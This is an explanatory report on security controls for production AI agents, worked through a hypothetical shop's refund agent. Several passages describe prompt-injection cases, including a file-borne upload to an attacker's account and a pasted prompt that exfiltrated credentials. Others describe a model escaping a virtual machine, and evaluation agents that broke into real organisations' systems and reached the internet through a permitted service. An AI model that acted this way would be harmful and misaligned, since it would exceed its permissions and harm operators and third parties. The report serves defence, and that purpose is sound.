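# Established, custom and unsolved controls for production AI agents

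## What has to be controlled, and how to sort the safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to reach a goal. The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the runtime, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and enforces rules. Companies use agents to write code, manage calendars and answer customers. In each case, the agent reads text its operator did not write, then acts with permissions the operator granted.

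In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, because security tooling and standards for agents are still immature. An operator therefore needs to know which safeguards carry over from older software, which ones it must build, and which properties nobody can yet guarantee.

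### One request through the loop

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent answers 10,000 customer messages a day. It may issue refunds of up to €50 each without human review, at no more than 20 a minute. Once the day's refunds pass €1,000, further refunds go to human review, and a hard budget stops all refunds at €2,000 a day. The daily limits matter because the rate limit alone would allow 20 refunds of €50 every minute, or €1.44 million a day.

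A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for €38 back. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps such a request goes through. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The runtime then collects the session history, any stored memory and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes them into a system prompt. It starts a message list with that prompt and the customer's message.

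The model receives the whole list and returns an output. The output may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it does, the runtime parses the call and runs the function. Here the first call might look up the order. The runtime appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model, whose next output might request a refund of €38. The loop ends when the model signals completion or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The gateway then sends the customer a reply.

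The shop's instructions, the complaint and the order record all go into one list. Pirch and colleagues find no robust boundary inside the model between instructions and data, so a sentence in a complaint can work as a command. Placing text in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions is called prompt injection.

But the runtime, not the model, runs the refund function, and money moves only when it does. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, concludes that operators should therefore treat model outputs as proposals, which must pass fixed checks before anything with a side effect happens.

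Chen and colleagues distinguish seven places where a control can act. For the kettle request, a prompt control screens the customer's message, and a planner control compares the proposed refund with the task. At the tool interface, a check rejects any unattended call for more than €50. Execution controls limit which files and network addresses the refund function can reach. Supply-chain controls act earlier, when the shop chooses which tools to install. Audit controls keep the record, and governance controls determine who may approve, stop or revoke.

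The order of the checks matters too. Graventure's *Enterprise Agentic Control Architecture* (2026), an unsigned reference design, divides the path of a request into thirteen stages. The model generates its proposal at stage five, and the tool runs at stage nine. A check of form and plausibility, a policy decision and a human approval come between the two. The design checks rate, budget and cumulative impact at stage ten, after the tool has run. That order would be a mistake for the shop, because a budget check after the payment can stop only the next refund, and the €2,000 would no longer be a hard limit.

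### Where the harm comes from

*How we contain Claude across products*, written by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic about their own agents, sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

Misuse can be malicious, as when a customer lies about the kettle, but it can also come from an employee who tells the agent to skip a check because it slows the queue.

Model misbehaviour is harm that no one asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report of 10 August about an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not reverse. Using a better model does not by itself remove this risk. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes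 but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Outside attackers can use prompt injection, but they can also attack other parts of the system. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, exploits permissions that the system never rechecks, and moves on to the neighbouring billing and refund agents.

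These sources are hard to tell apart in practice. An honest customer can paste in text that an attacker wrote, and an operator looking at one wrong refund may be unable to tell whether the customer lied or the model made an error. That is a good reason to prefer limits that hold whatever the cause. Anthropic's engineers give the example of keeping credentials out of the sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. No user, model or attacker can then extract the credentials from the sandbox. The shop's €50 cap works the same way.

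### Fixed rules and trained detectors

The €50 cap is a deterministic check, which applies fixed rules and gives the same result for the same input. A probabilistic check, usually a trained model, misses some fraction of cases. Anthropic uses one to approve or block its coding agent's commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions. If 1% of the shop's daily messages, or 100 messages, led the model to propose a wrong refund, a detector with the same miss rate would let about 17 of those refunds through each day.

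The miss rate also rises when an attacker keeps trying. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

Fixed rules don't suit every decision, because a deterministic check gives consistent verdicts but not always correct ones. The €50 rule will approve a €38 refund for a kettle that works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry body's brief, recommends deterministic controls for the execution environment and for access to tools, and warns against relying on detection alone. It also acknowledges that deterministic controls by themselves may reduce usefulness too much. A rule strict enough to stop every dishonest claim would turn away many honest customers. Detectors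 can sort the claims, provided that fixed limits cap the losses from dishonest claims they miss.

### Three questions that settle the class

The distinction between rules and detectors does not yet tell an operator what it can buy, what it must build and what it cannot have. For that, take one property at a time and ask:

1. Does an existing, widely tested mechanism enforce the property whatever the model outputs? If so, the control is established.
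2. If not, do the parts exist? If they do not, the control is unsolved.
3. If the parts exist, does joining them secure the property, or only make failure rarer? If the join secures it, the control is custom. If failure only becomes rarer, the control is unsolved.

The limit of 20 refunds a minute is established. A standard rate limiter outside the model counts the calls and refuses the twenty-first.

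The review threshold of €1,000 is custom. Counters, work queues and staff logins already exist, but the shop has to connect them. It must ensure that two simultaneous refunds cannot both pass the check when together they would push the total over the threshold, and that refunds made through any other route to the payment function are counted too. Once the shop does this correctly, the threshold holds whatever the model outputs.

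Determining whether the customer deserves the refund is an unsolved problem. The shop can compare the claim with the delivery record, ask for a photograph and run a fraud detector. Each check catches some bad claims, but none establishes that the kettle is broken. They therefore can't guarantee semantic validity, meaning that an output is right for the facts and the user's purpose as well as correct in form. The checks are still worth having, but the shop should set its daily budget assuming that some wrong refunds will get past them.

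Anthropic's experience suggests that the distinction between established and custom safeguards matters in practice. Across its products, the standard isolation software held, while a proxy its engineers had written to filter outgoing traffic let data escape. This is one company's record of a handful of incidents, so it is weak evidence on its own. A plausible explanation is that attackers have been testing the standard parts for far longer. Chen and colleagues find a related pattern in the research literature. Signing, attestation (signed statements about software that others can verify) and sandboxing are mature in neighbouring fields but only weakly integrated into agents. Of twelve defence systems they compared, eleven controlled tool calls and none protected the agent's stored memory.

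The class (established, custom or unsolved) applies to a single property of a product, not to the whole product. For example, a signature on a model file shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it, and that control is established. The signature does not show which data and training procedure produced the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and no known method shows this in general. A vendor who advertises signed models is therefore offering file integrity, not a promise about the model's origins.

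### Where published classifications disagree

Other authors published similar classifications in 2026, though they did not all measure the same thing. Graventure sorts areas of engineering into mature, custom and unsolved. This is close to the split used here, but it gives no tests or arguments for most of its placements, so this report treats it as a statement of the split, not as evidence for it. Pirch and colleagues ask which operating-system defences transfer directly to agents, which need adaptation, and which agent capabilities remain insecure by design. They survey nine mechanisms but do not assign all of them to a class. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for regulators on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, speculative. Fifteen of the twenty are rated currently deployable.

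Ansari's top rating means that a major provider has the technical basis of a mechanism in production, not that the mechanism secures the property an operator cares about. Ansari judges thirteen of the twenty adequate against an unsophisticated malicious user, but only three against a highly capable one.

| Safeguard | Graventure | Pirch and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing of tools | Mature | Transfers directly | Currently deployable |
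| Record of where retrieved text came from | Custom | Recommended, no class given | Currently deployable |
| Proof of which model produced an output | Partial checks, none sufficient | Not covered | Near-term or requires R&D |
| Separation of instructions from data | No entry of its own | No robust boundary | No entry of its own |
| Correctness of the output | Unsolved | Not covered | No entry of its own |

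Everyone agrees on sandboxing, although none of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested stopped every attack. Graventure's table lists logging as mature and cites the OpenTelemetry standard, but the same document later lists OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents as a known gap because they are not stable. Logging itself is a mature technique, but many agents do not use it properly. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents write plain log files that a malicious tool can overwrite.

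Ansari and Graventure differ on what counts as a record of retrieved text. Ansari gives the top rating because providers already sell features that log sources and attach citations, but notes that the model generates the citations and that the records are not tamper-evident. Graventure calls for a stronger record, which an operator must build: a digest of every retrieved passage (a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) that the system checks again at the moment of decision.

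Graventure and Ansari disagree more about the future of proving which model ran than about what is possible today. Graventure suggests repeated benchmarks, statistical monitoring and a contractual duty on the provider to announce changes, but considers none of them sufficient alone. Ansari expects hardware attestation to be feasible within two to three years and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions, not missing technology. Mathematical proofs of each model run are further off because producing them for the largest models takes orders of magnitude too much computation.

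Graventure's list of unsolved areas surprisingly omits the separation of instructions from data, and mentions prompt injection only later, among the residual risks. Pirch and colleagues treat this separation as the hard case. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and block its execution, but language models have no widely adopted equivalent.

Ansari's scale and the three questions differ most on reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer. Ansari rates trace monitoring as currently deployable because three providers expose traces in some form, but accepts that current evidence does not establish that a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. A second rater re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and placed this one a step lower. A trace in which the shop's agent says it checked the delivery record does not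 prove that it did, and the runtime's log of tool calls is much better evidence.

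## Confine where the agent runs and what it can reach

The published classifications all list sandboxing among the safeguards that operators can use today. Cloud companies have long run programs from unrelated customers on the same machines, and the software that isolates those programs does not depend on who or what wrote them. An agent's operator has to choose how strongly to isolate the agent and then decide what it can reach, which is the harder decision.

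### What each mechanism blocks

Programs open files and send network traffic through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how many of these calls reach the kernel of the host, the machine on which everything runs.

A program in an operating-system sandbox still calls the host kernel, but the kernel enforces restrictions on it. Seatbelt provides this kind of sandbox on macOS, and bubblewrap does so on Linux. The sandbox starts almost instantly, but a bug in the host kernel can defeat these restrictions. It is less clear how much weaker this makes the sandbox than a virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents, leaves that question open for Seatbelt because the answer depends on the assumed attacker.

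A container combines several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give the program its own list of processes and network interfaces, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter named seccomp blocks system calls that the operator has not allowed. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter as the most important security boundary of the three. The operator has to allow enough calls for the software to work, but a long list leaves much of the kernel open to attack. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

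gVisor, which came out of Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself. If the program asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and the host never receives the request. Some requests do require help from the host, but gVisor then makes its own call from a small permitted set and never passes the original through. An attacker would therefore have to break both kernels, which share no code, as gVisor's developers explain. They also list what their software does not stop, including attacks that read data through side effects of the processor. Nor does it help if an attacker takes over the program inside and uses the access that the operator gave it.

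A virtual machine has its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel still has to get past the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the devices. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Agache and colleagues at Amazon built Firecracker, a monitor with about 50,000 lines, by leaving out devices that server programs rarely need. A Firecracker machine starts its application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, while an ordinary virtual machine takes seconds to start. Amazon has used Firecracker to run its customers' code since 2018. *SideKernel* names two hosted sandboxes for agents that now rely on it, E2B and Vercel Sandbox.

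| Mechanism | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Start-up | What the operator gives up | What security staff can see from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt, bubblewrap | Host kernel or its policy | Almost none | A separate kernel | Ordinary processes |
| Container with call filter | Host kernel, through an allowed call | Container start | Software that needs a blocked call | Ordinary processes |
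| gVisor | gVisor's kernel and the host's | Container start | Some kernel features, and speed in work with many system calls | gVisor's own monitoring feed, not the inner processes |
| Ordinary virtual machine | The monitor or the host code beneath it | Seconds | Memory and density | One opaque process |
| Firecracker | A much smaller monitor or the host code beneath it | Under 125 ms | Windows, graphics, USB and other devices | One opaque process per machine |

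Speed is rarely a good reason to choose weaker isolation. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Speed matters more for an agent that runs thousands of tiny programs. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python call, for which the overhead of a container or small virtual machine can be disproportionate.

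These mechanisms are established, but they can be broken. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity, escaped from a standard QEMU virtual machine three times, the last time after the tester had rebuilt QEMU from its newest source. The tester had told the model to escape and let it work for hours, so this was a much harsher test than most agents will give their sandbox. It still shows that a virtual machine is secure only until someone finds an exploitable bug in it, and that capable models now find such bugs. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the tester's diagnosis that there was too much attackable code, and even running the machine with a display adds some.

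That is an argument for small monitors and fast patching. But the simplest way to reduce the attackable code is to give the agent no way to run programs. The shop's refund agent can look up an order, request a refund and reply, but it has no shell, so it cannot run the kind of program that such an escape requires.

### Three products and three walls

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic describes a different design for each of three products. Each design depended largely on whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

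On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and the files disappear with the session. This poses little risk to the user, but the agent cannot work on the user's own files. Claude Code, the coding agent, needs those files, so it runs on the developer's machine inside a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox. There it can read files, write only within the project folder and, by default, reach no network. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Claude Cowork serves office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to read shell commands. It runs code in a full virtual machine that contains the user's chosen folder and almost nothing else from the host.

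Anthropic first ran Cowork's entire agent loop inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the agent could not run and the user got no explanation. The engineers then moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which they judge reduced security only slightly. They also moved locally installed tool servers outside, so the virtual machine no longer confines them. An administrator has to decide whether to trust these servers, as with any other software.

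The confinement held in all three products, but Claude Code read project settings too early. A project folder can contain a settings file with commands that run at start-up. Claude Code read that file before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a stranger's project could run commands before the user consented. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this general kind. The fix was to read project settings only after the user had answered. Any runtime must have its confinement in place before it processes anything an outsider could have written, including configuration.

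Cowork's strong isolation also made the agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors staff computers for signs of intrusion. On a computer running Cowork, this software could detect only a single process, not the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. A company that needs to watch an agent as it works should decide how to do so before choosing a virtual machine. For example, it could put a sensor inside the machine or record the network traffic going in and out.

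### A mature mechanism, partly applied

Anthropic had the resources to build an isolation boundary suited to each product. Pirch and colleagues tested the protection people get when they install an open-source agent with its recommended settings. They chose the most popular project from each of four groups: OpenClaw, a general assistant with many features; IronClaw, a rewrite that prioritizes security; Nanobot, which has a small core; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container with extra restrictions.

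Each agent faced sixteen attack scenarios, with up to three trials per scenario. A scenario counted as failed if the attack succeeded in any trial. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded which files the agent accessed and which connections it made, so the results did not depend on the agent's own report. Every test started from the same saved machine state.

OpenClaw failed all sixteen scenarios, NemoClaw eleven, and IronClaw and Nanobot seven each. Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, partly because these agents lack the features under attack. IronClaw's seven failures are therefore out of twelve. Sorted by the mechanism that should have stopped them, the successful attacks were:

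| Mechanism | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tool calls and added code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users, tools and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Filtering of network traffic and messages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

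OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default. Only 2 of 15 sandboxing attacks worked against the three agents that ran in a sandbox, and Pirch and colleagues attributed both to minor mistakes. Against the same three agents, 11 of 13 attacks on the isolation between users, tools and memory worked. No agent prevented one user from obtaining another user's data or prevented messages to people outside the conversation.

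A sandbox cannot prevent the leak between users, because it separates the agent from the host, and both users' data are on the agent's side. NemoClaw has the most complete sandbox of the four, yet the agent inside it still mixes its users' sessions. IronClaw confines the tools it calls directly, but not those it reaches through a server using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools. In both products, the sandboxing mechanism is mature but incompletely applied. A buyer who sees a product described as "sandboxed" should therefore ask which tools run inside the sandbox and which users' data share it.

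A system failed a scenario if it failed even one of three trials, so the counts show which failures are possible, not how often they happen. The results also depend on the model. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw failed five scenarios instead of sixteen, although the researchers did not adapt their prompts to the new model. IronClaw failed six instead of seven. It no longer failed the scenario that tested for leaks between users, but GPT-5.5 still fetched the other user's secret before redacting it in the reply. The redaction helped, but the model should never have been able to reach the secret.

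### Building the boundary

Confining an agent starts with a list of what its task needs. The refund agent must read one customer's order and the shop's refund rules, propose a refund and send a reply. It needs a connection to the model, but no browser and no general access to files. The list should also state who may share a sandbox. Given the results of Pirch and colleagues, the shop should give each conversation its own sandbox, containing only that customer's history. Even if the shop started a new Firecracker machine for every one of its 10,000 daily messages, starting them all would take less than 21 minutes of machine time a day.

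Next, the shop mounts only the files on the list, so that no others are visible inside the sandbox. A read-only copy of the refund rules and an empty temporary folder are enough. For agents that must edit documents, Cowork offers a useful middle setting that lets them read and write but not delete. Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. The runtime must follow a link before checking the resulting path, or a link in a permitted folder can lead out of it.

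Credentials should stay outside the environment where the agent runs. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no sign that it was an attack. In Anthropic's view, a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach and a network rule that blocked the upload would have worked.

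An agent can still use a credential that it cannot read. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenShell, a runtime from Nvidia, does this with a separate supervisor program. The sandbox's only network path leads to the supervisor, which checks each request against the operator's policy, adds the credential and makes the real connection. In the shop, a small refund service does the supervisor's job by holding the payment key and enforcing the €50 cap. The agent sends it only an order number and an amount.

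The supervisor has to run outside the agent's sandbox, because code that takes over a machine also controls any rules enforced there. Abdollahi and colleagues go further and run the agent and supervisor in separate virtual machines, which processor hardware isolates from each other and from the host. On their prototype, file performance and the delay on short messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. The design is still research on a development board, and a refund agent that runs no code hardly needs this much isolation.

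After deciding which files and keys the agent can reach, the shop denies it all network access. This is a separate step whichever isolation method the shop has chosen. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a sandboxed program can make network connections much as it could in a standard container, and the operator is responsible for network policy. An egress control is a rule on which outside addresses or functions a program may contact. Blocking everything is an established control because any firewall can do it.

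### Why an allowed domain is not a small opening

Once the shop lets the agent reach an outside service, an attacker may be able to use that service to take data. Cowork could reach api.anthropic.com because it needs Anthropic's service to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. Anthropic's filtering proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

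One domain can offer hundreds of functions to millions of account holders. The domain that handles Cowork's requests also accepts file uploads from anyone with an API key, so when Anthropic allowed the domain, it allowed those uploads too. Its engineers now treat each entry on the allowlist as permission to use every function available at that domain.

The standard isolation software held and the proxy failed partly because the isolation software has faced attackers for longer. The proxy also had the wrong rule, though it applied that rule correctly. A hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, keeps one machine's memory away from another's, and that rule is the same for every customer. The proxy's rule depended on what Anthropic wanted Cowork to do with one particular service, which other companies' testing could not have settled. Egress rules for specific functions are therefore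 a custom control even when every part of the proxy is standard.

The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It runs inside the virtual machine because the server cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other client. An attacker with full control of the machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy, a weakness that Abdollahi and colleagues set out to remove.

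Suppose the shop's payment provider offers refunds, payouts to new bank accounts and downloads of customer records, all at one address. If the agent's sandbox can reach that address, a request sent directly to the provider can bypass the €50 cap in the refund service. The sandbox should therefore allow requests to the refund service and the other functions on the list, but not to the provider itself. *Sandlock* notes that common sandboxing tools, including bubblewrap and gVisor, have no built-in rules for individual web functions, so the shop will have to build some of this. If the agent needs a function that also accepts other people's accounts, the rule has to check the account too, as Anthropic's now does.

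### Testing that the boundary is closed

The actual settings on a machine can differ from the documented ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked them to break into fictional targets inside test environments built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open, and nobody had checked. Anthropic found these cases in July, in a review of 141,006 test runs that it began only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

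In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed until August. It believes none of the four would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. No model had to defeat a sandbox to get out. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

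OpenAI's test environment restricted internet access but let agents fetch software packages from an internal service. In July 2026, agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet, and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI notes that its network controls had blocked a direct attempt shortly before. The incident resembles the Cowork upload more than Anthropic's forgotten setting, because a permitted service again allowed more than its operator intended. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and moved the tests into small virtual machines, initially with all outbound traffic blocked.

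Both companies were running models on hacking tasks with the usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer-service agent would try to break out of its environment. They are more useful for understanding configuration, which can fail in the same way around any agent.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI recommends continuous testing, because several harmless-looking changes over a few days can together reopen a gap.

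The shop can do most of this with an ordinary script, run inside the sandbox before each release and after every change to the network or the tools. The script tries to contact an outside address and the payment provider, read a file that the shop did not mount, and find the payment key. It also requests a €51 refund and the order of a customer from a different conversation. Every attempt should fail and leave an entry in a log outside the sandbox. If any attempt succeeds, the agent stays offline until the shop has closed the gap and rerun the whole script.

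## Give the agent an identity and authorise each action

With its sandbox closed, the shop's refund agent can reach money only through the refund service. The shop must still check which program sent each request and whether that program may make that particular refund. Mature software can do both checks, but the shop has to write the rules itself, and that is most of the difficulty.

### An identity the agent can prove

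Engineers call a running program a workload, and large companies have long needed ways for workloads to identify themselves to one another. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a workload in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. They combine existing protocols instead of proposing new ones. One of these is SPIFFE, a framework for identifying workloads that they describe as widely deployed and operationally mature.

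A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain (here the shop) and a path (here `refund-agent`). Any program could send this name, so a provisioning component checks where and how the agent is running when it starts. If the agent matches the shop's policy, the component issues a credential that ties the name to a new cryptographic key. The agent's runtime proves that it holds the key whenever it connects to the refund service, and the service proves its own identity in the same way. If a proxy between them ends the encrypted connection and opens another, this proof reaches only the proxy, so the runtime also has to sign the request.

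The credential soon expires and the platform replaces it automatically, so a stolen copy is useful only briefly. A static API key typically lasts a long time and works for whoever holds it. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys unsuitable for agents and say the model itself must not have access to any credential.

Many installations fall short of this. According to an August 2026 IETF draft, the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. In practice, all the agents in an installation share one credential, so the service cannot identify which agent acted. If the shop's marketing agent shared the refund agent's credential, no rule could let only the refund agent issue refunds.

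Even a perfect identity only shows the refund service that a request came from the refund agent. It doesn't authorise the refund, and the identity check still passes when a customer has tricked the agent into sending the request.

### Scopes and the Model Context Protocol

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to a service. An authorisation server issues an access token that lists scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders" or "request refunds". The service rejects any call whose token lacks the necessary scope.

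The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth in this way to control access to outside tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, a protected server refuses a client that calls without a token. Its response includes where to get one and may list the scopes needed. The user approves the access in a browser, and the client then sends the token with every request. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token for a harmless weather tool cannot open the shop's order system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass the client's token on to services behind it.

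The July release tightened these rules. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by the protocol's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), explains that a client must now check the issuer named in an authorisation server's response, which stops a malicious server from collecting codes meant for an honest one. Requests also name the tool in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the tool without reading the whole message. But the header doesn't include the refund amount, so a gateway that reads only the header cannot tell a €38 refund from a €5,000 one.

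Authorisation remains optional in MCP. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output take their credentials from the environment, so the operator has to keep those credentials away from the model. An assessor should also check how the client responds when a token lacks a scope. The server identifies the missing scope, and the client normally requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so an agent's permissions can grow over a long task. The specification also lets clients that act on their own behalf abandon the request, which is the better setting for an unattended refund agent.

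### One rule and three requests

A scope called "request refunds" is too coarse for the shop, which also needs to check the refund amount and whose order it is. To do that, it needs a policy engine, software that decides whether to allow a requested action by evaluating written rules. Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are widely used policy engines. The refund service sends the engine the actor, the action, the resource and the surrounding facts, called the context. The engine returns allow or deny, and the refund service must enforce that decision. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) cites OPA's use in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, as a mature example of deterministic checks on proposed changes.

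The shop's first rule might look like this:

```
ALLOW a request if
    actor           is  refund-agent
    action          is  request_refund
    resource        is  an order
    order.customer  =   conversation.customer
    order.status    =   delivered
    amount          >   €0
    amount          <=  €50
    amount          <=  order.price_paid
DENY everything else
```

Separate counters enforce the limit of 20 refunds a minute and the daily limits.

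In the kettle case, the model proposes a refund of €38 and the runtime sends the order number and amount to the refund service. The service takes the customer's identity from the login session and looks up the order in the shop's database. The order belongs to this customer, the parcel was delivered and the kettle cost €38. Every condition holds, so the engine returns "allow" and the service pays.

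A second customer pastes in text that leads the model to request €45 for somebody else's order. The agent's identity is genuine, its token has the right scope and the amount is under the cap. But the engine returns deny because the customer on the order is not the customer in the conversation, and it can do so without anyone working out why the model made the request.

A third customer has bought a coffee machine for €240. He falsely reports a fault and requests his refund in five parts of €48. Each request satisfies the rule, so he gets the full €240 without any employee seeing the case, although the shop wanted staff to review any refund above €50. The engine applied the rule correctly, but the rule's author had limited the amount per call when they meant to limit the total per purchase.

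### Where the shop's own work begins

The shop's refund policy might tell staff to "refund goods that arrive damaged, and ask a supervisor about expensive ones." No database has a reliable field for "damaged", and "expensive" has become an amount per call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that help translate policies into enforceable rules, including some that generate checking code or extract rules from policy documents. The resulting rules are correct only if they preserve the intended restriction, which a policy engine cannot check. A generated draft may save time, but someone who knows the refund desk should read it and test it against past cases.

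The shop also has to decide which facts the engine may rely on. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to permit an action, and a document does not gain that authority by being in the agent's context.

| Fact | Where the refund service gets it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Its short-lived credential | Someone who has stolen the key |
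| Customer's identity | The login session | Someone using a stolen account |
| Price and delivery status | The order database | Anyone who can edit orders |
| Order number and amount | The model's tool call | Anyone who can influence the model |
| "It arrived broken" | The customer's message | The customer |

The service can accept the order number and amount from the model because the rule tests those values. It shouldn't accept the customer's identity from the model, because if the runtime had let the model fill in that field, the second customer's request could have passed.

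Koch makes this idea precise for engineering work. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties that it can establish, and the system trusts only the overlap between that list and what the source claims:

trusted properties = claimed properties ∩ properties the source can establish

A passing software test doesn't show that a person approved the code's release, just as a courier's delivery record doesn't show that the kettle in the parcel works.

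To stop the coffee-machine fraud, the rule has to cover a sequence of actions:

```
DENY a request if
    amount + earlier unreviewed refunds on this order > €50
```

The engine now needs a record of earlier calls. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that keep this record as a graph or a series of events and test each new call against it. These systems enforce a rule only over the calls they observe, so the shop's total has to include refunds from every route, as its daily review threshold does.

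*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design that tracks a session's history and budgets and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one request at a time and that the restrictions are adequate. The shop can satisfy the first assumption with the same database techniques that protect the daily threshold from simultaneous refunds.

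Nobody can guarantee the second assumption. A customer who can no longer split one refund may spread false claims over five orders, or open more accounts to get around a limit per customer. The engine is an established control, and a correct running total is a custom one. Rules that anticipate every harmful sequence are an unsolved control, so the shop still needs its daily limits for frauds the rules don't anticipate.

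### Permission at the moment of action

A correct decision can also go out of date. Suppose a supervisor approves an €80 refund, which then waits in a queue. Meanwhile, a colleague refunds the same order by telephone. If the refund service checks only that an approval exists, the customer gets the money twice.

Koch's September 2026 proposal addresses this problem for agents that write software or design hardware. An approval applies to one exact version of an item and one exact version of the policy, each identified by its digest. Immediately before the code goes live or the board goes to the factory, the runtime checks in one indivisible step that both digests still match, that nobody has revoked the authority, that the action is within its scope and that nobody has already used the approval. If any check fails, the runtime stops the action. For the shop, the equivalent is to reread the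 order and mark the approval as used in the same database transaction that commits the service to paying.

Koch gives no measurements of how well this works in production. Tests of the reference software show that a program can apply the rules consistently, but the software that runs agents did not yet include the most advanced checks, and the planned comparison with ordinary reviews has not been done. The final recheck is still worth copying because the failure it prevents is easy to demonstrate, though the evidence for the rest of the framework is much weaker.

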